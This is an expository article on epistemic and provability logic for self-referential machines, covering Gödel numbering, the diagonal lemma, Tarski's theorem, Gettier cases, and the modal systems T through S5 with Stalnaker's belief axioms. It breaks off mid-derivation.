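# Formal Logics of Knowledge and Provability for Self-Referential Machines

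## Machines, theories and sentences about themselves

Formal logics of knowledge and provability are systems of axioms for the words "knows" and "proves". Logicians use them to study idealised reasoners and to work out which claims a reasoner can make about its own knowledge without contradicting itself. The field combines epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, with the results of Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Stephen Kleene in the 1930s on the limits of proof, definition and computation. Much of the field's difficulty comes from self-reference, because a reasoner that can do arithmetic can also form sentences about its own sentences.

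Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines a machine that lists everything it knows. The list might begin with "1 + 1 = 2", then "there are infinitely many primes", and at some point include a sentence about the machine itself, "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". These entries cause no trouble. But suppose there is a sentence G that is true exactly when G never appears on the list. If the machine lists G, then G is false, and if it never lists G, then G is a truth missing from the list. To work out what the machine can consistently list about its own list, we first need to establish that arithmetic contains sentences like G.

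### From a machine to a theory

A *theory*, in logic, is a set of formal sentences closed under logical consequence: whatever follows from its members is also a member. The standard theory of the whole numbers is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA. Its language has a sign for zero, a sign S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, builds it in two stages. Seven axioms come first, and these make up a weaker theory called Q, or Robinson arithmetic:

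- Zero is not the next number after anything.
- If Sx = Sy, then x = y.
- Every number is either zero or the next number after some number.
- x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y).
- x × 0 = 0, and x × Sy = x + (x × y).

PA adds the principle of induction to Q. For any formula P, if P holds of zero, and P holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then P holds of every number. Without induction, Q cannot even prove that x + y = y + x.

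PA has infinitely many theorems, but a single program can list them all. A proof is a finite series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and a short program can check whether a text is a proof. The listing program goes through all finite texts in order of length, checks each one, and prints the last line of every proof it finds. Logicians call a set *recursively enumerable* if some program lists its members.

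Listing is weaker than deciding, because a sentence that has not turned up after a million steps may still turn up later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the standard example, the set of numbers of programs that halt when given their own number as input. A program can list this set, but no program can decide for every number whether it belongs, and no program can list the numbers outside the set.

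Programs are finite texts, so they too have numbers. The number of a program is its *index*, and W_e is the set of numbers that the program with index e lists. Every recursively enumerable set has infinitely many indices, because padding a program with useless steps, such as adding a number and then subtracting it, changes its index but not its output. A machine that knows "its own code" therefore knows one of the many indices of the set it lists.

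Given any program that lists axioms, one can mechanically construct a program that lists all their logical consequences. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) relies on this fact. For a logician's purposes, then, a machine that lists sentences and draws every consequence from them is a theory, and Alexander identifies the machine with the set of sentences it knows. It does not matter how the machine works inside or whether it is conscious or intelligent, and Alexander's 2011 paper puts the last two questions outside its scope.

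A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if it proves only sentences that are true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, Q cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers, so adding the denial of that law to Q as a new axiom gives a theory that is consistent even though the axiom is false.

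### Sentences as numbers

The sentences of PA are about numbers. To get sentences about sentences, Gödel gave every formula a number, now called its *Gödel number*. His 1931 scheme used products of powers of primes. Oberhoff recommends a simpler scheme that reads the signs of the alphabet as digits. If 1 stands for S, 2 for the sign of zero, 3 for + and 4 for =, then "S0 + S0 = SS0", the formal version of "1 + 1 = 2", becomes 123124112. No single scheme is the right one, as Saitou and Noguchi (2026) point out in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, but they had to choose one to check Gödel's proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. A scheme must let a program translate from formulas to numbers and back. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the Gödel number of the sentence φ. Inside a formula, it stands for the expression SS…S0 that names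 this number.

Once formulas are coded as numbers, operations on text, such as joining two strings, replacing a variable or checking a proof, become operations on numbers. Oberhoff proves that Q, and therefore PA, *represents* every computable function. This means that for each such function f there is a formula with which the theory can prove, whenever f(x) = y, that y is the only output for x. Arithmetic can also express "x is in W_e" as "some number encodes a computation in which program e lists x". If such a computation exists, PA can prove that it does by checking its steps, but if program e never lists x, PA may have no proof of that.

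### The diagonal lemma

The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Such a D is a *fixed point* of A. In plain words, D is provably equivalent to the claim that D's own number has the property A. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* needs nothing beyond substitution:

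1. A program can take the number of a formula with one free variable, put the numeral for n in place of the variable, and compute the number of the result. PA therefore has a formula Sub(x, n, y), which means "y is the number of the sentence that results from putting n into formula number x".
2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y[A(y) ∧ Sub(x, x, y)]. It means that formula number x, applied to its own number, yields a sentence whose number has the property A.
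3. B(x) has a number of its own. Call it k, and let D be the sentence B(k).
4. Formula number k, applied to k, is B(k), which is D. PA can carry out this computation, and proves that ⌜D⌝ is the only y for which Sub(k, k, y) holds. So D holds exactly if A(⌜D⌝) does.

This is not circular, because D contains k and instructions for computing D's number from k. It does not contain its own number, which would be impossible under the usual coding schemes.

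To build the sentence G, let e be an index of the machine's list and let A(x) be the formula "x is not in W_e". The lemma supplies a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ⌜G⌝ ∉ W_e, and Alexander uses this sentence in his argument about machine knowledge. A sound machine cannot list G, so G is true and the list is incomplete. Adding G does not complete the list, because the longer list has a different index and the lemma supplies a new sentence for that index. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is a sharper result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence neither proved nor disproved.

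### The same device for programs

Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. Any computable function f that is defined for every number can be treated as a way of turning program x into program f(x). The theorem states that for every such f there is some n such that programs n and f(n) compute the same function, and so W_n = W_f(n). The texts of the two programs may differ. For example, if f(x) = x + 1, the theorem implies that some two consecutive programs in the numbering compute the same function.

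The theorem lets a programmer write a program that uses its own index, as though the index were already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives from it a program that lists only its own index, so that W_n = {n}, and another that prints its own code whatever input it receives. The theorem is so closely related to the diagonal lemma that Oberhoff proves the lemma by writing a small program and running it on its own code.

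The recursion theorem lets the axioms for a machine with knowledge of itself mention the index of the very machine that lists their consequences. This seems circular, because the axioms require the index and the index depends on the axioms. Alexander writes the axioms with an arbitrary number n in place of the index, and computes from n the index f(n) of a machine that lists their consequences. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which machines n and f(n) list the same sentences. With that n, the axioms refer to a machine that lists their own consequences. Showing that they are true, or even consistent, takes further proof.

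### Why arithmetic cannot define its own truth

The language of arithmetic can express "is on the list" but not "is true". Tarski's theorem of 1933 is that no formula True(x) in that language applies to exactly the numbers of the true arithmetical sentences.

The proof is short. Suppose there were such a formula. Then True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ would hold for every arithmetical sentence φ. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x), and it yields a sentence L with

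L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

Suppose a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic has a formula True(x) for which it proves True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). L is a formal version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". By assumption, the theory also proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, and the two equivalences together give L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction. Hence there is no such formula.

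A formula of arithmetic defines membership in W_e, so G can be constructed, and it exposes a gap in the list. The same construction does not yield L as a sentence of arithmetic, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth. Since every recursively enumerable set has a defining formula, no program lists exactly the truths of arithmetic.

Tarski's theorem also limits what a machine can express about itself. A machine that includes PA can state its own consistency in one sentence, which says that the number of "0 = S0" is not in W_e. It cannot state its soundness in the same way, because soundness is the claim that everything in W_e is true, and the machine's language has no predicate for truth. The direct substitute is an infinite family of sentences, ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e → φ, with one member for each φ. A machine that can express such claims may still be unable to prove them. By Gödel's second incompleteness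 theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency, at least when the consistency claim is stated in its standard form.

### Operators and predicates

One can add the word "knows" to the language of arithmetic as an operator or as a predicate. An *operator* attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, so from φ one forms Kφ. A *predicate* attaches to a name or a number, as "is prime" does, so from ⌜φ⌝ one forms K(⌜φ⌝). De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023) set out both readings in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*. The diagonal lemma applies directly only to the predicate.

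The diagonal lemma applies to a formula A(x) whose variable x stands for a number. If K is a predicate, K(x) is such a formula, and so is "the negation of sentence number x is known". Applied to the latter, the lemma gives a sentence D with D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝), from which the knower paradox starts. If K is an operator, this construction fails, because "Kx" with a number in place of x is no more a sentence than "not 7" is. Alexander makes this especially clear by treating each Kφ as a new, indivisible symbol. In a propositional language with an operator but no arithmetic, an author who wants a self-referring sentence must assume one as an axiom, as *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) does.

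Treating knowledge as an operator limits what can be expressed. "Everything the machine knows is in W_e" is a statement about all sentences at once, but an operator can express it only through a separate instance for each sentence. The operator also does not fully prevent self-reference. If a machine accepts Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e for every φ, then K corresponds exactly to the arithmetical predicate "x ∈ W_e", and applying the diagonal lemma to that predicate gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬KG.

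Results by Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason pushed researchers away from predicates of knowledge and towards operators, but Perlis shows in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that operators are no safer once their language has equal means of self-reference. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that the predicates' susceptibility to paradox does not justify their neglect in philosophy. The choice between operator and predicate therefore determines how self-reference enters the language and which extra assumptions it needs.

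### What the idealisation leaves out

The machine in these theorems has unlimited time and memory, draws every logical consequence of what it knows, receives no input while it runs, and never withdraws a line from its list. People meet none of these conditions. No physical computer meets the first two, because its memory runs out after finitely many lines and even a single axiom has infinitely many consequences. Lean resembles the proof checker inside the definition of PA, but it checks proofs that people or other programs submit and does not try to list every theorem. A program that learns from its users has a list that depends on what they tell it, and one that corrects its earlier answers has no single growing list.

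Alexander calls his assumptions about the machine plausible and thinks they require little of it. Closure under logic seems to require a lot, however, since it means the machine knows every tautology, including those too long for anyone to write down. The assumption also limits the impossibility proofs, which typically rely on the machine knowing whatever follows from what it knows. That premise is false of real reasoners, so proofs that use it do not apply to them as they stand. A real reasoner may hold for years a set of beliefs from which an ideal machine would immediately derive a contradiction.

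## Knowledge as justified true belief, and Gettier's objection

Alexander's machine knows, by definition, every sentence on its list. A person needs more than acceptance to know a sentence, since the sentences a person accepts may include mistakes and lucky guesses. The best-known account of what more is needed is that knowledge is *justified true belief*. Most philosophers now think this account fails, but the logics of machine knowledge still use parts of it.

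### The end of Plato's *Theaetetus*

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, probably written in about 369 BC, Socrates asks a young mathematician, Theaetetus, what knowledge is. Theaetetus first suggests perception, and Socrates refutes him. Theaetetus then proposes true judgement, also translated as "true opinion" or "true belief".

Socrates answers with an example from the law courts of Athens (English translation on Perseus). Jurors hear about a robbery, which only an eyewitness can know about. A skilled speaker persuades them, and their verdict happens to be correct. The jurors have a true judgement without knowledge, so the two must differ.

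Socrates attributes the jurors' lack of knowledge both to the short time allowed for speeches and to their reliance on hearsay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* points out that these explanations seem incompatible. If time is the problem, a longer trial could give the jurors knowledge, but if only eyewitnesses can know, no trial could.

Theaetetus then remembers hearing that knowledge is true judgement *with an account* (*logos* in Greek). Socrates first develops this into a theory that to give an account of a thing is to break it down into its elements. Elements have no elements of their own, so on this theory we can know syllables but not letters. Socrates objects that if the syllable SO is just S and O, then anyone who knows the syllable knows the letters. If it is something more than them, it has no parts and is as unknowable as a letter.

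He then tries three meanings of "account":

- *Putting the judgement into words.* This is too easy to separate knowledge from true judgement.
- *Listing the thing's elements.* Someone could write the letters of "Theaetetus" in the right order and still not understand how letters form syllables and names.
- *Giving the mark that distinguishes the thing from everything else.* A judgement must already pick out Theaetetus to be about him at all, so a further judgement about his distinguishing mark adds nothing. If the account requires *knowledge* of the mark, the definition is circular.

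The dialogue ends there, without a definition. Textbooks nonetheless often credit Plato with the justified-true-belief account, as OpenStax's *Knowledge* does. Other dialogues give the claim some support. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that knowledge differs from true opinion by including an account of the reason why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato's view is that knowledge is true belief with an explanation of why the belief is true. This requires more than justification in the modern sense, because a person can have strong evidence that something is true without being able to explain why.

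The reading of Plato as a source of the justified-true-belief definition is also recent. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, shows that in the first half of the twentieth century philosophers and historians generally read Plato as treating knowledge and belief as different in kind. Their interpretations began to shift in the mid-1950s, when more philosophers were coming to see knowledge as a kind of belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, made the definition famous by attacking it, but he was more cautious than the textbooks about attributing it to Plato. He said only, in a footnote, that Plato appears to discuss a definition of this kind in the *Theaetetus* and may endorse one in the *Meno*.

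### The three conditions

According to the definition, a person S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier found definitions similar to justified true belief in the work of A. J. Ayer, who wrote in 1956 of having "the right to be sure", and Roderick Chisholm, who wrote in 1957 of "adequate evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls the definition's wide acceptance among philosophers a convenient fiction, since mostly its critics spelled it out.

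The truth condition is the least disputed. Nobody can know that 84 is prime, because it isn't. A statement can be true even if nobody can establish it. For example, a coin that nobody checks has still landed heads or tails.

A few philosophers have rejected the belief condition. Colin Radford imagined a quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but who also gets most of his other history answers right. Radford thought that the contestant knows the date, because he learned it and never forgot it, but does not believe it. Others reply that he believes it tacitly, or that he is too unsure to know it.

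The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. If William is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know it. Justification in this sense does not require anyone to have given an argument. Most people know that five plus five is ten without ever having tried to justify it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. *Internalists* hold that it depends only on the believer's own mental states, such as the evidence the believer has. *Externalists* also count facts outside the believer's mind, such as how often the method used to form the belief produces true beliefs.

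### Gettier's two cases

Gettier argued in three pages that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know. His argument needs two assumptions, which he stated before giving his cases:

- *Justification is fallible.* A person can be justified in believing something false.
- *Deduction preserves justification.* If S is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and S deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q.

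In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is therefore true, and he is justified in believing it, but he does not know it, because its truth depends on the coins in his own pocket and he based his belief on the coins in Jones's.

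In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift in a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks three place names at random and deduces "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Boston", along with the same sentence for Barcelona and for Brest-Litovsk. The deductions are valid, since P entails "P or Q" for any Q. In fact, Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith has a justified true belief in the Barcelona sentence, but he does not know that it is true.

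Both cases have the same structure. Smith starts from a justified false belief, which is possible because justification is fallible, and deduces a conclusion that is true for an unrelated reason. The conclusion is also justified, because deduction preserves justification. Someone could defend the definition by denying either assumption, but both denials have consequences that are hard to accept. Florida International University's *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier’s “Is JTB Knowledge?”* describes an older conception on which knowledge rests on deduction from self-evident truths. That conception blocks Gettier's argument by ruling out justified false beliefs, but it also excludes most of what people ordinarily claim to know, such as who owns which car. Denying that deduction preserves justification would mean that Smith is justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford but not in believing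 the weaker claim that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

Examples like these are much older than Gettier's paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks towards it, and finds water under a rock at that spot. Bertrand Russell described someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

### Repairs and their difficulties

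After 1963, many philosophers looked for a further condition, or a replacement for justification, that would exclude Gettier's cases. One obvious candidate requires that S not infer the belief from anything false. Smith fails this condition in both cases. But some beliefs involve no inference. Suppose that James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, but a real dog lies out of view a few feet away. James has a justified true belief that he did not infer from a falsehood, yet he seems not to know that there is a dog in the field.

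*Reliabilism* replaces justification with the requirement that the belief come from a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. The standard difficulty for this view is an example that Alvin Goldman published and got from Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through a county full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. Eyesight is a reliable process, but Henry seems to be right only by luck.

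A reliabilist could reply that eyesight is not reliable for spotting barns in that county. This leads to the *generality problem*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard objections to reliabilism. One can describe the process behind any belief more broadly or more narrowly, and the choice of description can change whether the process counts as reliable.

Other proposals define knowledge partly by what would have happened in other possible situations. Robert Nozick required a belief to be *sensitive*, meaning that S would not believe P if P were false. Most philosophers now reject this condition, partly because of what it implies about scepticism. Under this condition, George can know that he has hands, but he cannot know that he is not a handless victim of a deceiving demon, because such a victim would still believe that he had hands.

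In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed *safety* instead. S's belief that P is safe if P is true in all nearby possible situations in which S believes it. George's belief about the demon can be safe if such deception is not a real danger in his world.

Juan Comesaña gives a counterexample to safety, the condition that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Judy is giving every guest at a Halloween party the same, correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the hosts will move the party elsewhere. One guest nearly comes in a realistic Michael costume but chooses something else at the last moment. He believes Judy's directions, and Comesaña holds that he knows where the party is, although his belief could easily have been false. Defenders of safety can reply that the situation in which he wears the Michael costume is not "nearby", but then they need to explain what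 makes a situation nearby. Timothy Williamson accepts that it may be impossible to explain this without already deciding whether the person knows.

### Williamson: knowledge first

Williamson does not think that this counts against safety, because he does not use safety to define knowledge. In his view, often called *knowledge first*, knowledge cannot be analysed as belief plus further conditions. Knowing entails belief and truth, but a necessary condition need not be part of a definition. For example, everything red is coloured, but it seems impossible to define "red" as "coloured" plus some further property without mentioning red again. Williamson treats knowledge as a mental state in its own right and uses it to explain other notions, such as evidence, which he identifies with what a person knows.

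The many failed definitions fit this view but do not prove it, since philosophers may not have found the right condition yet. Treating knowledge as basic also provides no test for hard cases, such as whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn.

### The definition applied to neural networks

Recent work applies these definitions to trained neural networks, mostly large language models, and much of the difficulty lies in the belief condition. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reviews five philosophical definitions and gives a formal version of each for language models. One comes from Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is just true belief. He excludes lucky guesses by arguing that a guess is not a belief, because a real belief belongs to a system of related beliefs.

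*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) starts from justified true belief and measures belief as a model's degree of confidence. The models it tested were confident and accurate when given correct and relevant evidence, but their responses were inconsistent when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence, which a rational reasoner should ignore, reduced their confidence and accuracy.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs, but assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a model without access to tracking data tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whatever happens inside the model. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, also finds that the classical definition does not straightforwardly apply. He offers two substitutes. The internalist one is well-calibrated confidence backed by checks of the evidence,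 and the externalist one is reliability that people have established by testing. In his view, the knowledge belongs mainly to the practice of the people who train, validate and correct the system.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) also applies Gettier's problem to software design. It describes systems that treat a statement as knowledge although nothing connects its justification to the fact that would make it true. The comparison is loose, because Smith's conclusions are true, while a statement accepted in this way may well be false.

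### Does mathematical knowledge escape?

The idealised machine of these logics gets every sentence by proof rather than observation. If its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, everything it proves is true, so it never has the justified false belief that Gettier's argument requires. The condition against false premises works better here than it did for James and the dog, because a sound machine infers everything from its axioms and so meets the condition automatically.

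This protection requires true axioms. A machine can prove a truth from a false axiom, which gives a Gettier case in arithmetic. Luck can remain even when the axioms are true. If a programmer picked a true axiom at random, the machine would prove only truths from it, but one could still doubt that the machine knew them.

Conditions about other possible situations help little in mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that sensitivity does not apply to necessary truths, because there is no possible situation in which they are false. Safety, in the simple form above, counts even a lucky guess at a true arithmetical sentence as safe, because the sentence is true in every possible situation.

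### What a formal logic keeps

In a logic of knowledge, the truth condition is an axiom, Kφ → φ, which logicians call *factivity*. Belief often has no separate symbol, because for a machine that lists sentences, listing φ takes the place of believing it. Gettier's assumption about deduction corresponds to the principle that if the machine knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ. This principle is stronger than Gettier's, since he required the person to actually carry out the deduction.

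Logicians have treated justification in three ways. Some leave it out and let K be an undefined symbol that obeys certain axioms. This suits Williamson's view, although one can use such a logic without accepting his view. Others read justification as formal proof, and Marchal (2016) argues in *Self and Soul, from Logic to Experience* that incompleteness makes the definition in the *Theaetetus* non-trivial for machines. Still others add names for individual reasons to the language, so that a formula can state which reason supports which sentence. This distinction matters in Saul Kripke's red-barn variant of the barn case.

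## Axioms for a knowledge operator

If K is an undefined symbol, its meaning must come from the axioms it obeys and from a rule for deciding when sentences containing it are true. The logician Jaakko Hintikka provided both in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), extending earlier work by G. H. von Wright. He explained knowledge in terms of the possibilities that an agent, or knower, can rule out. Most logics of knowledge still start from this idea, but logicians disagree about the axioms, especially those about knowing what one knows.

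### Possible worlds

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but not see it. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q be "there is a dog in the yard". Any hen in the yard clucks constantly, and any dog is silent. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe can rule out both worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the world with only a hen from the world with a hen and a dog. She knows p because it is true in both of the worlds she cannot tell apart, but she does not know q because it is true in only one of them.

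A *Kripke model* makes this precise. It consists of a set of worlds, a relation R between worlds, and a list of which basic sentences are true at which world. R is the *accessibility relation*, and wRv means that an agent at world w cannot rule out world v. The rule for K is:

Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every v such that wRv.

¬K¬φ is therefore true at w when φ is true at one or more accessible worlds, which means that φ is consistent with what the agent knows.

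The rule also applies to knowledge about knowledge. Zoe knows p at both worlds she cannot tell apart, so KKp is true. She does not know q at either world, so K¬Kq is also true.

### Five principles

Many principles about K hold in a model only if R has certain properties. To test a principle, logicians fix the worlds and R, then check whether the principle is true under every assignment of truth values to the basic sentences.

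*Distribution* is the axiom K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). It places no condition on R, because if φ → ψ and φ are true at every accessible world, so is ψ. The reason to accept it is that deduction extends knowledge. Someone who knows that the library closes on public holidays and that today is a public holiday can work out that the library is closed.

*Necessitation* is the rule that once the system proves φ, one may add Kφ. It also holds for any R, since a theorem is true at every world. The rule applies only to theorems, whereas the axiom φ → Kφ would mean that the agent knows every truth. The case for necessitation is that an ideal reasoner can prove whatever we can prove in the logic that describes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* notes, anyone who represents knowledge with Kripke models has to accept both distribution and necessitation.

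*Factivity*, Kφ → φ, requires R to be *reflexive*, meaning that every world is accessible from itself. If w is accessible from itself, whatever is true at all worlds accessible from w is true at w. If w is not accessible from itself, we can make p false at w and true everywhere else, so that Kp is true at w although p is false there. The axiom is the truth condition from the justified-true-belief definition, and Hintikka took it to be the main difference between knowledge and belief.

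*Positive introspection*, Kφ → KKφ, requires R to be *transitive* (if wRv and vRu, then wRu). KKφ is true at w when φ is true at every world two steps from w, and transitivity ensures that all of those worlds are also one step from w. Hintikka defended the axiom by arguing that someone who claims to know φ is committed to standing by φ whatever new information turns up, rather than by claiming that people can inspect their own minds. He therefore took the possibilities open to an agent to be situations in which the agent knows at least as much as now. An agent who knows φ now also knows it in all of those situations, so KKφ is true.

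*Negative introspection*, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, requires R to be *Euclidean*, meaning that if wRv and wRu, then vRu. If the agent at w does not know φ, then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. In a Euclidean model, u is accessible from every world accessible from w, so the agent does not know φ at any of them. The axiom suits the perfectly rational agents of game theory and computer science, who have a complete overview of the possibilities and of their own information.

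Hintikka rejected negative introspection. If an agent could learn more than it now knows, the better-informed situation is one of its present possibilities. Once it has learned more, the earlier situation is no longer a possibility, because the agent knew less there. R is therefore not symmetric, whereas every reflexive and Euclidean relation is.

A simpler objection is that negative introspection fails for anyone who can be confidently wrong. In Gettier's story about the Ford, Smith does not know that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones does not own one. But Smith has excellent evidence and thinks he knows, so he does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

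### From T to S5

The standard systems all include distribution and necessitation, and differ in what they add.

| System | Added axioms | Accessibility relation |
|---|---|---|
| T | Factivity | Reflexive |
| S4 | Factivity, positive introspection | Reflexive and transitive |
| S4.2 | The axioms of S4, and ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ | Reflexive, transitive and confluent |
| S5 | Factivity, negative introspection | Reflexive and Euclidean |

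S4.2 adds the axiom that if, for all the agent knows, it knows φ, then it knows that φ may be true. An accessibility relation is *confluent* if any two worlds accessible from the same world have an accessible world in common.

Each system proves everything that the systems above it in the table prove, and more. S5 does not need positive introspection as a separate axiom because it follows from the other two. Suppose that R is reflexive and Euclidean. If wRv, then since wRw, the Euclidean condition gives vRw, so R is symmetric. If wRv and vRu, then vRw by symmetry, and the Euclidean condition gives wRu, so R is transitive. A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an *equivalence relation*, and it sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart.

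Philosophers and logicians have defended several of these systems. Hintikka's views come closest to S4, and Wolfgang Lenzen proposed S4.2 in 1978. Many computer scientists use S5, including Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi in their 1995 textbook. We can prove which axioms go with which accessibility relation, but whether accessibility should mean "impossible to tell apart" depends on what knowledge is.

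### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The axioms of T do not imply positive introspection, as a small model shows. Ruth is looking at a distant tree that is 18, 19 or 20 metres tall. By eye she can tell apart heights that differ by two metres, but not heights that differ by one. Let p be "the tree is less than 20 metres tall".

| World | Height | p | Accessible worlds | Kp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
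| w₁ | 18 m | True | w₁, w₂ | True |
| w₂ | 19 m | True | w₁, w₂, w₃ | False |
| w₃ | 20 m | False | w₂, w₃ | False |

Suppose the tree is 18 metres tall. Ruth knows p, because p is true at both w₁ and w₂. But for all she knows, the tree is 19 metres tall, and in that case she would not know p. So at w₁, Kp is true and KKp is false. R is reflexive but not transitive, since w₁ leads to w₂ and w₂ leads to w₃, but w₁ does not lead to w₃.

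This proves only that positive introspection *can* fail. Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that it does fail for people. His example is also about a tree, which the short-sighted Mr Magoo sees from a distance. Suppose that the tree is 600 inches tall, and write hᵢ for "the tree is i inches tall". The argument makes these assumptions:

- *Margin for error.* Magoo knows that he cannot judge the height to the nearest inch. So for every i, he knows that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall: K(hᵢ₊₁ → ¬K¬hᵢ).
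- *Deduction.* Magoo knows whatever follows from what he knows, at least on this subject.
- *Positive introspection.* If Magoo knows something about the tree's height, he knows that he knows it.
- *A starting point.* Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall: K¬h₀.

The contradiction takes many small steps:

1. From K¬h₀, positive introspection gives KK¬h₀.
2. The margin for error gives K(h₁ → ¬K¬h₀).
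3. Magoo can combine the two. If the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it is not 0 inches tall, but he does know that. So he knows that it is not 1 inch tall: K¬h₁.
4. The same reasoning takes him from K¬h₁ to K¬h₂, and after 600 rounds he has K¬h₆₀₀.

But the tree is 600 inches tall, so by factivity he cannot know that it isn't. One of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson concludes that it is positive introspection.

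Many critics instead reject the margin-for-error premise. Williamson supports it with the safety condition on knowledge. If the tree is i + 1 inches tall and Magoo believes that it is not i inches tall, he could easily have held the same belief about a slightly shorter tree and been wrong. The critics argue that this support requires either an implausible reading of safety or assumptions like the one behind the sorites paradox, that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous?* defends the premise against this charge while discussing Williamson's more general argument against the view that there are mental conditions we are always in a position to know we are in.

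The repetition in step 4 is also open to doubt. The margin for error applies to what Magoo can know by looking. He can see that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but he knows that it is not 1 inch tall only by *reasoning* about the limits of his eyesight. If we use separate operators for knowledge by sight and knowledge by reasoning, the first round works but the second does not, because we have not shown that he can *see* that the tree is not 1 inch tall. This seems to me the most convincing reply, although a defender of Williamson could answer that knowledge by reasoning has a margin for error too.

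Other philosophers defend positive introspection directly. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, start from the view that we learn about our attitude to a claim by thinking about the claim, not about ourselves. They argue that this supports a version of the principle on which someone who knows p is *in a position* to know that she knows. Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, rejects three strategies from Williamson's book for showing that positive introspection fails even in the most favourable circumstances.

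Williamson's argument does not apply to a machine that lists theorems, because the margin for error in his Mr. Magoo example comes from inexact observation, and a machine that checks proofs makes no observations.

### Joining knowledge to belief

S4.2 looks like an arbitrary stopping point between S4 and S5, but Stalnaker (2016), in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, a paper that first appeared in 2006, gives a reason to adopt it. He adds a belief operator B to S4 and links it to K. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* sets out his axioms:

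- *Consistency:* Bφ → ¬B¬φ. The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation.
- *Knowledge implies belief:* Kφ → Bφ.
- *Access to beliefs:* Bφ → KBφ, and ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ. The agent knows what it believes and what it does not.
- *Strong belief:* Bφ → BKφ. Whatever the agent believes, it believes that it knows.

Access to beliefs is more plausible than negative introspection for knowledge, because whether Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford depends only on Smith, while knowing it also depends on Jones.

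From these axioms one can prove that belief is the same as possible knowledge:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ.

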